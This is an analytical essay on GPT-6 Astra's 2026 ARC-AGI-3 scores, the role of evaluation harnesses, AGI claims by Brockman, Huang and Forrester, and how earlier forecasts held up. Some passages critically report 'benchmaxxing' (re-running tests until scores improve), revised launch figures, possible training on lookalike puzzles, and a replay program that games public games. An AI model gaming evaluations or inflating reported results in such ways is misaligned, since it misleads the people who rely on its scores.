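ARC Prize had published both scores by the first day. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a launch-day note on his blog about software and AI, led with the 99.9% but followed it immediately with the 62.7% and the cost of each. Buntz (2026) put the 62.7% first in his headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Four days after the release, Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) explained the difference to Spanish-speaking readers.

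A smaller complaint was that OpenAI had changed some of its figures. TNW reported that the journalist Emily Forlini had compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five metrics changed after publication. The ARC-AGI-3 score had also changed from the 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to reporters under embargo. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, used the term "benchmaxxing" for the general practice of re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what had changed.

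ARC Prize's table gives 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort, which probably explains the 99.9% figure. Choosing the best of six runs added 1.3 points, less than one game's worth, while the choice of harness added 37 points.

### How much the harness contributed

With OpenAI's estimate for Sol, the scores can be arranged so that the model and the harness change one at a time.

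| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra scored 99.9% with the memory features, 92 points above Sol's 7.8% without them. If the memory features are added first, they account for an estimated 22 or so of those points, and the switch from Sol to Astra accounts for the other 70. If the model is switched first, Astra accounts for 55 points and the memory features for 37. The new model accounts for more than half of the rise in either order. Sol's estimated score with the memory features would have to be above 53% to change that, and Sol scored only 38.3% with them on the public games, which seem to be easier.

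Some critics gave the harness much more credit for the score. TNW concluded that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, while the product on sale was a model. But it acknowledged that the harness uses documented features that any developer can call, so a customer can buy both parts. Live Science's October review, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, went further, saying that researchers and benchmark makers had warned that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimization. It also described the harness as inaccessible to rival developers.

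Neither description fits ARC Prize's account. The Provider Adapter harness differs from the Standard one in how it handles memory, and ARC Prize does not mention any advice about the games. Rivals can't use OpenAI's features with their own models, but they can enter the category, which ARC Prize defines as running a model with whatever its provider designed for managing long conversations. ARC Prize has published the code for both harnesses and plans to report both results from now on.

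The memory features can be defended as general, since OpenAI had introduced them for its products, not for these games, and Chollet had accepted settings of that kind in July. Intenex argued persuasively that the original set-up was an unreasonable handicap. Intenex also argued that if a harness alone could bring a model to a near-perfect score, the model and harness together were effectively AGI, in the sense of passing the best-known test of it. This second argument treats passing the test as sufficient for AGI, which its makers have denied since before ARC-AGI-3 existed.

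A better reason for caution is that the Provider Adapter harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. The notes show how Astra played in the Standard harness, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it played the same way in the run that scored 99.9%.

The objection about harnesses does not apply to the rise in scores on the Standard harness. ARC Prize had reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May, but it made its prompt clearer in June, so the strictest comparison starts with Opus 4.8's 1.5% on 1 June. The record rose from there to Astra's 62.7% in three months. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at the high setting, where it scored 30.16% and Astra scored 54.8%.

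The 62.7% also gives some indication of efficiency, which ARC Prize reported only for the other harness. Since no level earns more than 115%, Astra must have finished at least 55% of the levels by weight. If it finished all of them at a steady pace, it used about 26% more actions than the median person who finished. OpenAI had estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored higher on games that are probably harder, with only its own notes for memory.

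### The claims that AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on launch day that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and closed the briefing with the words quoted in its headline. According to Live Science, he predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model.

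TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Brockman may have had that score in mind, but the remarks Axios reported don't tie his belief to any one test, and they are his own opinion. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, notes that OpenAI as a company stopped short of calling Astra AGI.

OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economic work, which puzzle games do not measure. EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks. Astra did worse than Sol on a version of GDPval run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which covers 44 occupations. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows across several applications, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. Neither these results nor the ARC score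 settles whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that he credited more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and announced that another 400,000 of its processors were on the way. According to Fortune (2026), he had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. Fortune also quoted a crypto executive who called Huang the "most credible referee".

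Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He also said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." He was right about the missing definition. The omission matters more because Huang had already said that AGI was here shortly before ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, when no model could score 1% on it. Since Huang made the same claim before scores rose, the rise does not support it.

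The research company Forrester did define AGI, and had written its definition in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* looks for three abilities: learning by oneself, collaborating and building tools. Forrester judged that Astra clearly met the standard for tools but barely met the one for learning, since what Astra learns in a game disappears when the run ends. It called collaboration the "thin leg", but counted Astra as AGI at the first of four stages. It also argued that independent critics were moving the goalposts, and that several requirements in one of Marcus's bets looked more like superintelligence.

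Forrester published its criteria a year ahead, which makes its judgement easier to check than Huang's. But its evidence for tools mixes two tests. It says Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's harness and wrote its own software libraries as it played, though Astra wrote those libraries in PRO-LONG, which gave it a place to run code. Forrester's definition is also undemanding. A system at its first stage works within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by "general".

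### Marcus on symbolic world models

Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the evening of the release and called it very tentative. He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance and that its success on ARC-AGI was "great and impressive", though not proof of AGI. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where a computer can check the answers. He reproduced ARC Prize's post with both scores but did not object to the harness.

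Marcus was most interested in the shorthand. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly built and used them in some of its most impressive work.

He has a point, because Astra's notes name objects, give them properties and list operations on them in order, which is close to what he said AI would need. Astra also wrote these symbols itself, while in the refinement systems of 2025 the symbolic part was a program that people had written around the model.

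That difference can also count against Marcus. If a language model trained at great scale develops symbolic notation when a task calls for it, nobody had to build symbols into its design, and Sutton's bitter lesson explains the outcome at least as well as Marcus's theory does. OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra works, as Marcus complained, so no one can rule out a symbolic component. It is also unclear how much of Astra's success depended on the notation, because its best scores came in the harness where ARC Prize couldn't read the reasoning.

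Marcus called the robustness of this ability "THE key question". Researchers could answer it by testing the model on games whose rules differ from ARC's in ways Astra's makers did not expect. Marcus also noted that enthusiasts had received early access and skeptics had not, and predicted that the excitement would fade, as it had after earlier releases. Mitchell, Romero and Bouchard appear to have published nothing about Astra's scores.

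### ARC Prize's refusal and Chollet's surprise

In March, ARC Prize called its dataset evidence that AGI did not exist. In September, it described Astra as a step change in what leading models can do and a milestone worth celebrating, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking. In the statement OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

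ARC Prize gave two reasons for the refusal. It had said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it said the test was limited. The games have a narrow scope and a fixed format, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal, while the real world is more complex and open.

The refusal is consistent with that earlier statement. But the games had the same limits in March, and ARC Prize did not treat them as a reason to doubt what the low scores meant. ARC Prize had also based its case that AGI had not arrived on a visible gap between people and machines. Once that gap closed on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize could still say that it lacked proof of AGI, but it no longer had a test of its own showing that AGI had not arrived.

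In a post that another user copied into intenex's thread, Chollet recalled that when ARC-AGI-3 came out he had expected a leading model to saturate it "in about a year", depending on how much companies targeted it. He wrote that the progress Astra represents "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated." He expected the pace to surprise many people and to challenge opinions they had formed by using older models. Pixel Magazine, citing The Decoder, reported that he had also moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date, but didn't give the date.

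Chollet's arithmetic is correct. ARC-AGI-3 was just over five months old when Astra saturated it, and the interval is still only about seven months if counted from a similar forecast he posted in February. One forum user doubted that the difference between six months and a year meant much, and another thought it meant little unless one knew how much more computation companies were using. Chollet also gave the Standard harness score as 66%, but ARC Prize's published table lists 62.7%.

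He had forecast that saturation would depend on explicit targeting. In his post, he reported the surprise but didn't say how much targeting he thought there had been.

### What training may have contributed

OpenAI's footnote about not targeting ARC-AGI-3 covers the two harness settings, not the training data. Astra came out more than five months after the public games, so OpenAI had time to train it on similar games, but it is unknown whether OpenAI did.

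Scale may also explain the scores. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas. In intenex's thread, one commenter argued that bigger models with more computation usually end up solving ARC's tests, and that the new ideas ARC Prize calls for turn out to be unnecessary. Astra's scores fit that view better than the view that scale has stopped helping. But OpenAI credits the model to combined progress in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from practice on the right kind of problem.

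A leak of the hidden games is less likely. It is possible because ARC Prize had already tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol on them, but there is no sign that OpenAI used the games. The private set of 55 other games would be a cleaner test, but ARC Prize reserves it for the competition.

If Astra had become much better at learning in general, other tests should show it, but their results are mixed. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, even though Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score was an eighth of Astra's. Astra hallucinated much less on one knowledge test, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The company released a harder version of the index the next day, and in its 7 September table Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks, had put Astra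 clearly first from the start.

Pixel Magazine also pointed to Epoch's new set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, of which Astra solved two and every other model none. Nobody could have trained a model on their solutions, so the result is good evidence that Astra can go beyond known material. It is much weaker evidence about learning an unfamiliar game, which depends on exploration rather than accumulated mathematics. Guanghan Ning's private games would be a more relevant test, since they had already shown that Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 carried over to them only in part. There seems to be no published result for Astra on those games.

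### October 2026 and the next test

Press coverage had cooled by October, although the arguments still rested mostly on measurements from early September. Live Science cited the flat score from Artificial Analysis without mentioning the newer index. Entrepreneur listed the 99.9% among Astra's "genuinely striking" numbers, then explained how much depends on the harness. It also cited Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who describes current systems as "jagged AGI", superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. Astra fits that description, since it plays new games with half the moves a person needs but does worse than its predecessor on banking support.

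On 28 October, EconoTimes still reported the two September scores as Astra's results. No higher verified score on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have appeared by then, and the 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness left almost no room for one. ARC Prize does not appear to have published the 2026 competition's results on the private games, which would show what entrants can do without a commercial model.

ARC Prize has not announced a fourth version of the test. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. The first three versions used puzzles that ordinary people could solve within minutes, but most people can't design a better AI model or make an original discovery on request. Failing a test of these abilities would therefore not show that an AI lacked something every person has.

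## Predictions and criteria checked against the results

Before the results on these tests came in, some people forecast how long a test would last, and others said what would or would not convince them that AGI had arrived. These statements allow a stricter check than later reactions, because the people making them did not yet know the scores.

### Weighing a failure and a rise by the same rule

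A low score supports a view only if the view made that score more likely. The chances of passing and failing add up to 100%, so a view that makes failure more likely makes success less likely, and a later success counts against it. The two results need not count equally, because how far each should move an opinion depends on how many times more likely that result is if the view is true than if it is false.

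Take the view that language models can't adapt to anything new, and someone who starts out undecided about it. Suppose that early models had a 90% chance of failing a new ARC test if the view is right and a 45% chance if it is wrong. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) Failure is then twice as likely if the skeptic is right. The factor is no bigger because ARC Prize picks tasks that current models can't do, which makes a low first score fairly likely in any case. Now suppose that a steep rise within about a year has a 10% chance if the view is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong, so that it is six times as likely if the skeptic is mistaken. The odds on the skeptic's view change like this:

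```
Before any result          1 : 1      50%
After the early failure    2 : 1      67%
After the rise             2 : 6      25%
```

The failure was evidence for the skeptic's view, but an undecided person should still doubt that view more than they did at the start.

Targeting and harnesses are reasons to raise the 10%. Scores could have risen without the models being able to adapt if companies trained them on lookalike puzzles or a harness supplied part of the solution.

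| What may have helped the score | Chance of the rise if the skeptic is right | Chance if the skeptic is wrong | Factor against the skeptic | Confidence in the view after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 60% | 6 | 25% |
| A harness did some of the work | 15% | 60% | 4 | 33% |
| Companies probably targeted the test | 30% | 60% | 2 | 50% |
| Both | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 57% |
| Scores would have risen regardless | 60% | 60% | 1 | 67% |

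The last row is the only one in which the rise in scores provides no evidence about whether models can adapt. It requires a skeptic to believe that models that can't adapt were just as likely to improve their scores as models that can. Anyone who believed that in the spring of 2025 had no reason to expect the low scores to last.

A skeptic who discounts the rise because models may have practiced on similar puzzles has to discount the failure too. A model that can adapt may still score low if it hasn't practiced. Kamradt explained the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 in nearly this way when he said that companies had trained their models mostly for programming. If the failure was only 1.2 times as likely under the skeptic's view, and the rise was twice as likely if that view is wrong, confidence in the view falls from 50% to about 38%.

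The evidence on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that skeptics are right to discount AI scores, but only partly. GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its score when Mitchell's group replaced the digits with punctuation.

### Bouchard and New Year's Day

In a May 2025 footnote to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Bouchard wrote that he would not be at all surprised if the top score on ARC-AGI-2 was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The best verified score on that day was GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2%. On 7 January, Bouchard noted that the score had stayed under 60%, "although only by 6%." ARC Prize announced Land's 72.9%, above his 60% threshold, 33 days after the forecast's deadline.

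He had said only that the result would not surprise him, not that he expected it, so a score of 70% would not have proved him wrong. A firmer prediction in the body of the post also held. He suspected that the deadline for at least one attention-grabbing forecast of AGI would pass before anyone solved ARC-AGI-2. He was thinking of Elon Musk's claim that AGI would exist by the end of 2025. He added that he had no idea how long the test would last.

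His forecast of the trend was much less accurate. He wrote that models would probably be "somewhat better" in two years, "but only somewhat", and told readers to watch the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which he thought would track progress toward AGI better than any other measure he knew. The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 84.6% in nine months.

Bouchard's January reply raised doubts about measures of that kind. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, on how easily companies can game public benchmarks. He said he didn't know whether companies were training on their own versions of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and suggested that a benchmark may mean less the more a company cares about it. He now thought that economically useful work was probably one of the best tests. These doubts are reasonable but not wholly new. In May 2025 he had argued that companies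 patch their models' famous mistakes, though he still recommended the leaderboard as the best guide available. He also looked forward to ARC-AGI-3, which would be open to the same kind of gaming.

He had set his threshold at 60% because that was the average person's score, a figure some people distrust. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, tentatively suggests that some of the puzzles have two or three equally valid answers, so even an ideal solver would get at most half of those right. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 92.5%, which limits how common such puzzles can be. If an ideal solver gets half of the ambiguous puzzles right, they can make up at most 15% of the test, unless models have learned which answers the designers prefer. Ambiguity would then explain at most 7.5 of the 40 points between the average person and a perfect score.

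### The claim that scaling would not close the gap

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, Kamradt of ARC Prize predicted that the gaps in ability it highlighted would not close simply from "scaling up" (reposted in Willison, 2025). The foundation's preview report on ARC-AGI-3, published in August 2025, still carried the slogan that AGI needed new ideas. By February 2026, the gap on ARC-AGI-2 had closed.

Whether this refutes Kamradt depends on what closed it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way to do it without much fluid intelligence. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles like ARC's, has a program check the answers, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the cycle. This could produce millions of practice puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule a hidden task might use. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened to its first two tests.

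Given that explanation, Kamradt's claim about scaling holds only if scaling means making models larger and training them on more ordinary text. A loop that generates millions of practice puzzles also improves skill through more data and computation, and it needs no new idea about intelligence. A reader in 2025 who took the claim to mean that more data and computation would leave the scores low would have been misled.

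ARC Prize's other forecast for ARC-AGI-2, made in its December 2025 review, was that refinement methods would push AI reasoning further in 2026. Land's system did so in February, but Deep Think overtook it within days.

### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

In February 2026, Chollet forecast that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. That was too slow if one accepts Astra's score with OpenAI's memory features. With ARC Prize's minimal harness, Astra reached only 62.7%, so by that measure the forecast could still prove right. Chollet didn't make that argument, and conceded that models had beaten his forecast.

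He had made the date depend on how much companies targeted the test but never estimated how much they would, so he could use the condition to excuse an early date or a late one. The condition also conflicts with what his colleague Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk. Donkers said a system trained on the public games probably wouldn't carry what it learned over to the hidden ones, because the games were too different.

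ARC Prize had designed the ARC-AGI-3 games to limit targeting. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has far more hidden games than public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as deliberately outside the range of the public ones, with few mechanics in common. If this design worked, targeting explains less of Astra's rise than of the rise on ARC-AGI-2, and the result should count more against the skeptics. If targeting explains most of Astra's rise, the design failed. A skeptic can argue either position, but can't consistently claim that the design made the games new and that targeting explains most of the rise.

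Kamradt said in the same interview that ARC Prize always asks companies whether and how they explicitly trained on ARC, so that it can pass on their answers. An answer from OpenAI about Astra would help more than any argument, but none seems to be public.

Donkers also made the boldest forecast of anyone at ARC Prize, which he stressed was his own view. He thought that only a system from a completely new paradigm would saturate ARC-AGI-3. Its success probably wouldn't come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it might not even use backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. He didn't expect a big company to solve the test by spending money and computation on it, and saw a real chance that an unknown developer would solve it instead. Six months later OpenAI solved it with Astra, a model from its largest training run. Donkers was wrong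 about who would succeed, and he gave no sign of expecting that spending would help. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's design, so it may include a new idea.

Lisan al Gaib, the X account that criticized the scoring, expected scores to climb suddenly in late 2026 or 2027, once models got better at learning from experience. The climb came between June and September 2026, slightly earlier than predicted. It is harder to confirm that learning from experience caused it, because Astra doesn't retain what it learns while playing a game after the run ends.

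In July, Romero forecast saturation by the end of the year, and he was close to right. He also expected that reaching 50% would depend more on scaffolding than on intelligence. OpenAI's results that month fitted this view, but Astra then passed 50% on the hidden games with the minimal harness, using notes it had written for itself. A better model had made up for much of the missing scaffolding, as Kamradt had predicted in the spring when he said that smarter models would need less and less of a harness.

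ARC Prize's forecast that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines was the clearest failure. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level. ARC Prize reported both its expectation and the failure, and said that by this measure Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity." The efficiency gap may have survived in the minimal harness, where Astra scored lower.

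ARC Prize's predictions about harnesses were more accurate. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that 2026 would bring significant progress on them and that the best general ideas would move from outside researchers into the companies' own services. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. Outside researchers first applied it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. OpenAI now similarly sells retained reasoning and compaction as features, although it may have developed them without outside help. Despite its prediction, ARC Prize left those features out of its official runs until September.

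### Criteria for AGI

A forecast can turn out wrong. Someone who sets a criterion can also quietly change it once a system comes close to meeting it, which people call moving the goalposts.

Chollet's criterion for AGI, which he set before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, is that nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize put the same idea more bluntly when it introduced its games: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." One commenter in intenex's thread was sure a fourth test would follow the third and drily suggested that everyone avoid the phrase "moving the goalposts". Chollet's criterion, though, calls for replacing a beaten test. A critic could fairly object if the new test were also hard for ordinary people, as a test of open-ended innovation probably would be.

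Another weakness of the criterion is that a single task of the right kind is enough to deny that AGI exists, but no finite number of beaten tests can show that no such task remains. Kamradt called the claim falsifiable, but only the half about AI failing these games was. Astra has largely falsified that half, at least on the hidden games that ARC Prize has used. This doesn't refute the half about AGI, because failing the games was only a reason to conclude that AGI doesn't exist.

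ARC Prize said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it kept to this position in September. In April it had been less careful, writing that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". A reader of only that post could reasonably have expected a different announcement in September.

No system has yet met ARC Prize's definition of beating the test. *ARC-AGI-3* requires human-level action efficiency on average across all 110 private games, and Astra's scores cover only the 55 semi-private ones.

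ARC Prize did change several of its rules during 2026, and the changes made things easier for AI:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 | Second-best player | Median player who finished the level |
| Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 | No harness beyond a minimal prompt | Two scores, one with the model maker's memory features |
| ARC-AGI-2 grand prize | An entry must reach 85% | The best team gets it, in the contest's final year |

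ARC Prize changed the baseline three weeks after the launch, when the best model still scored below 1%, so the change can't have been a reaction to a model's success. It began publishing two scores after OpenAI had shown how much the minimal harness lowered Sol's score. Publishing both looks more like a concession to the companies than an attempt to keep the scores low.

Marcus's record is harder to judge. On ARC, he took the same position on Astra as on the o3 preview, that success does not prove AGI. But Forrester accuses him of changing his criteria for AGI. Its post says that he helped develop the definition published at agidefinition.ai but answered Huang with ten requirements he names in a bet, and that several of these look more like requirements for superintelligence.

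A bet is a good way to fix a criterion because neither side can change the terms alone once the bet is made. But those terms don't necessarily make a good definition of general intelligence. If almost nobody could meet a requirement, a system's failure to meet it may decide the bet without showing that the system lacks general intelligence. Forrester doesn't list the ten requirements or check Astra against them, so a reader can't tell from its post how many are that hard. It also doesn't say whether Astra meets the definition that Marcus helped write, which would be a more direct test of whether he had changed his mind.

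The test of equal weight hardly applies to Marcus or Mitchell on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, because neither seems to have cited the low scores as support, so neither needs to make a matching concession for the high ones. Mitchell also chose to check the rules behind the models' answers before she knew how that check would turn out, and the results partly favoured the models.

### The companies and the enthusiasts

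OpenAI blamed the harness for Sol's low scores in July, then led with Astra's high harness score in September. These positions are consistent for Astra, since if retained reasoning is the fair way to test a model, it is fair whether the score is good or bad. But OpenAI's table did not treat the older models the same way, which made the gain look larger than it would have in a consistent comparison.

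Enthusiasts made a similar mistake about the launch by excusing low scores without evidence. A commenter in intenex's thread called ARC-AGI-3 more of a failure than its predecessors, claiming without a source that an ordinary model with a harness could have scored over 50% on the first day. The harness results in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* come from public games. Systems from Duke University and the company Symbolica AI solved all three games ARC Prize had released early, but Duke's system then scored zero on bp35, a game its builders hadn't seen.

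In the spring, ARC Prize said it would never put public-game scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. NVIDIA later published a headline about raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on public games. Its agent worked out the games for itself, which is much harder than replaying moves, but ARC Prize's warning still applies to its score.

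Of those who have declared AGI, Huang fails the consistency test most plainly, since he gave the same verdict before and after the scores rose. Tyler Cowen yielded a little. According to Bouchard's post, Cowen declared o3 to be AGI and said a day later that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it that. Bouchard had predicted that people whose AGI forecasts failed would avoid admitting it by declaring the latest model to be AGI. His prediction was about forecasts for 2027 and later, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

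OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used more than one standard for AGI. Commenters in intenex's thread quoted him describing it as roughly a median human whom one could hire as a remote co-worker. They also quoted a 2023 interview in which he said he wouldn't call the mission done if an AI couldn't discover novel physics, a standard few median humans could meet. ARC-AGI-3 measures neither ability, so Astra's score can't show whether it meets either standard.

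Forrester had published its criteria in advance and forecast that the lowest stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030. After Astra, it wrote that this stage had come "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although 2026 was within its own range. Its criteria also required a system to carry out interrelated tasks over several days. Forrester's post gives no evidence that Astra can do this, and puzzle games would be a poor test of it.

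### Claims before and after

Most forecasts of how long ARC-AGI-3 would remain unsolved, or of what it would take to solve it, were too pessimistic about AI progress. Chollet, Donkers, Lisan al Gaib and ARC Prize all expected models to do worse, or take longer, than they did. Musk's forecast was too optimistic, but it was about AGI rather than a test.

| Who | Claim before | Result | Claim after |
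|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | May 2025: the best ARC-AGI-2 score may be under 60% on 1 January 2026, and progress is slow | 54.2% on that day, 84.6% six weeks later | January 2026: companies can game benchmarks, and useful work is a better test |
| Chollet | February 2026: ARC-AGI-3 will last about a year, depending on targeting | 62.7% and 99.9% within seven months | Progress was about twice as fast as expected |
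| ARC Prize | Before the launch: action efficiency will still separate people from AI | Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels | Human parity on this measure, but no claim of AGI |
| Donkers | Spring 2026: only a new paradigm will saturate ARC-AGI-3 | A model from OpenAI's largest training run did | None found |
| Lisan al Gaib | Spring 2026: a sudden climb in late 2026 or 2027 | The climb came between June and September 2026 | None found |
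| Romero | July 2026: reaching 50% depends more on scaffolding than on intelligence | 62.7% with the minimal harness | None found |
| Marcus | December 2024: passing ARC may be necessary for AGI but is not sufficient | Models passed all three versions | September 2026: impressive, but not proof of AGI |
| OpenAI | July 2026: the official harness understates what Sol can do | Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games | September 2026: 99.9% with memory features, beside older models' scores without them |
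| Huang | March 2026: AGI is here | Below 1%, then 99.9% | September 2026: AGI has arrived |
| Forrester | August 2025: the first stage of AGI will come between 2026 and 2030 | Astra's scores in September 2026 | AGI is here, but "barely competent" |
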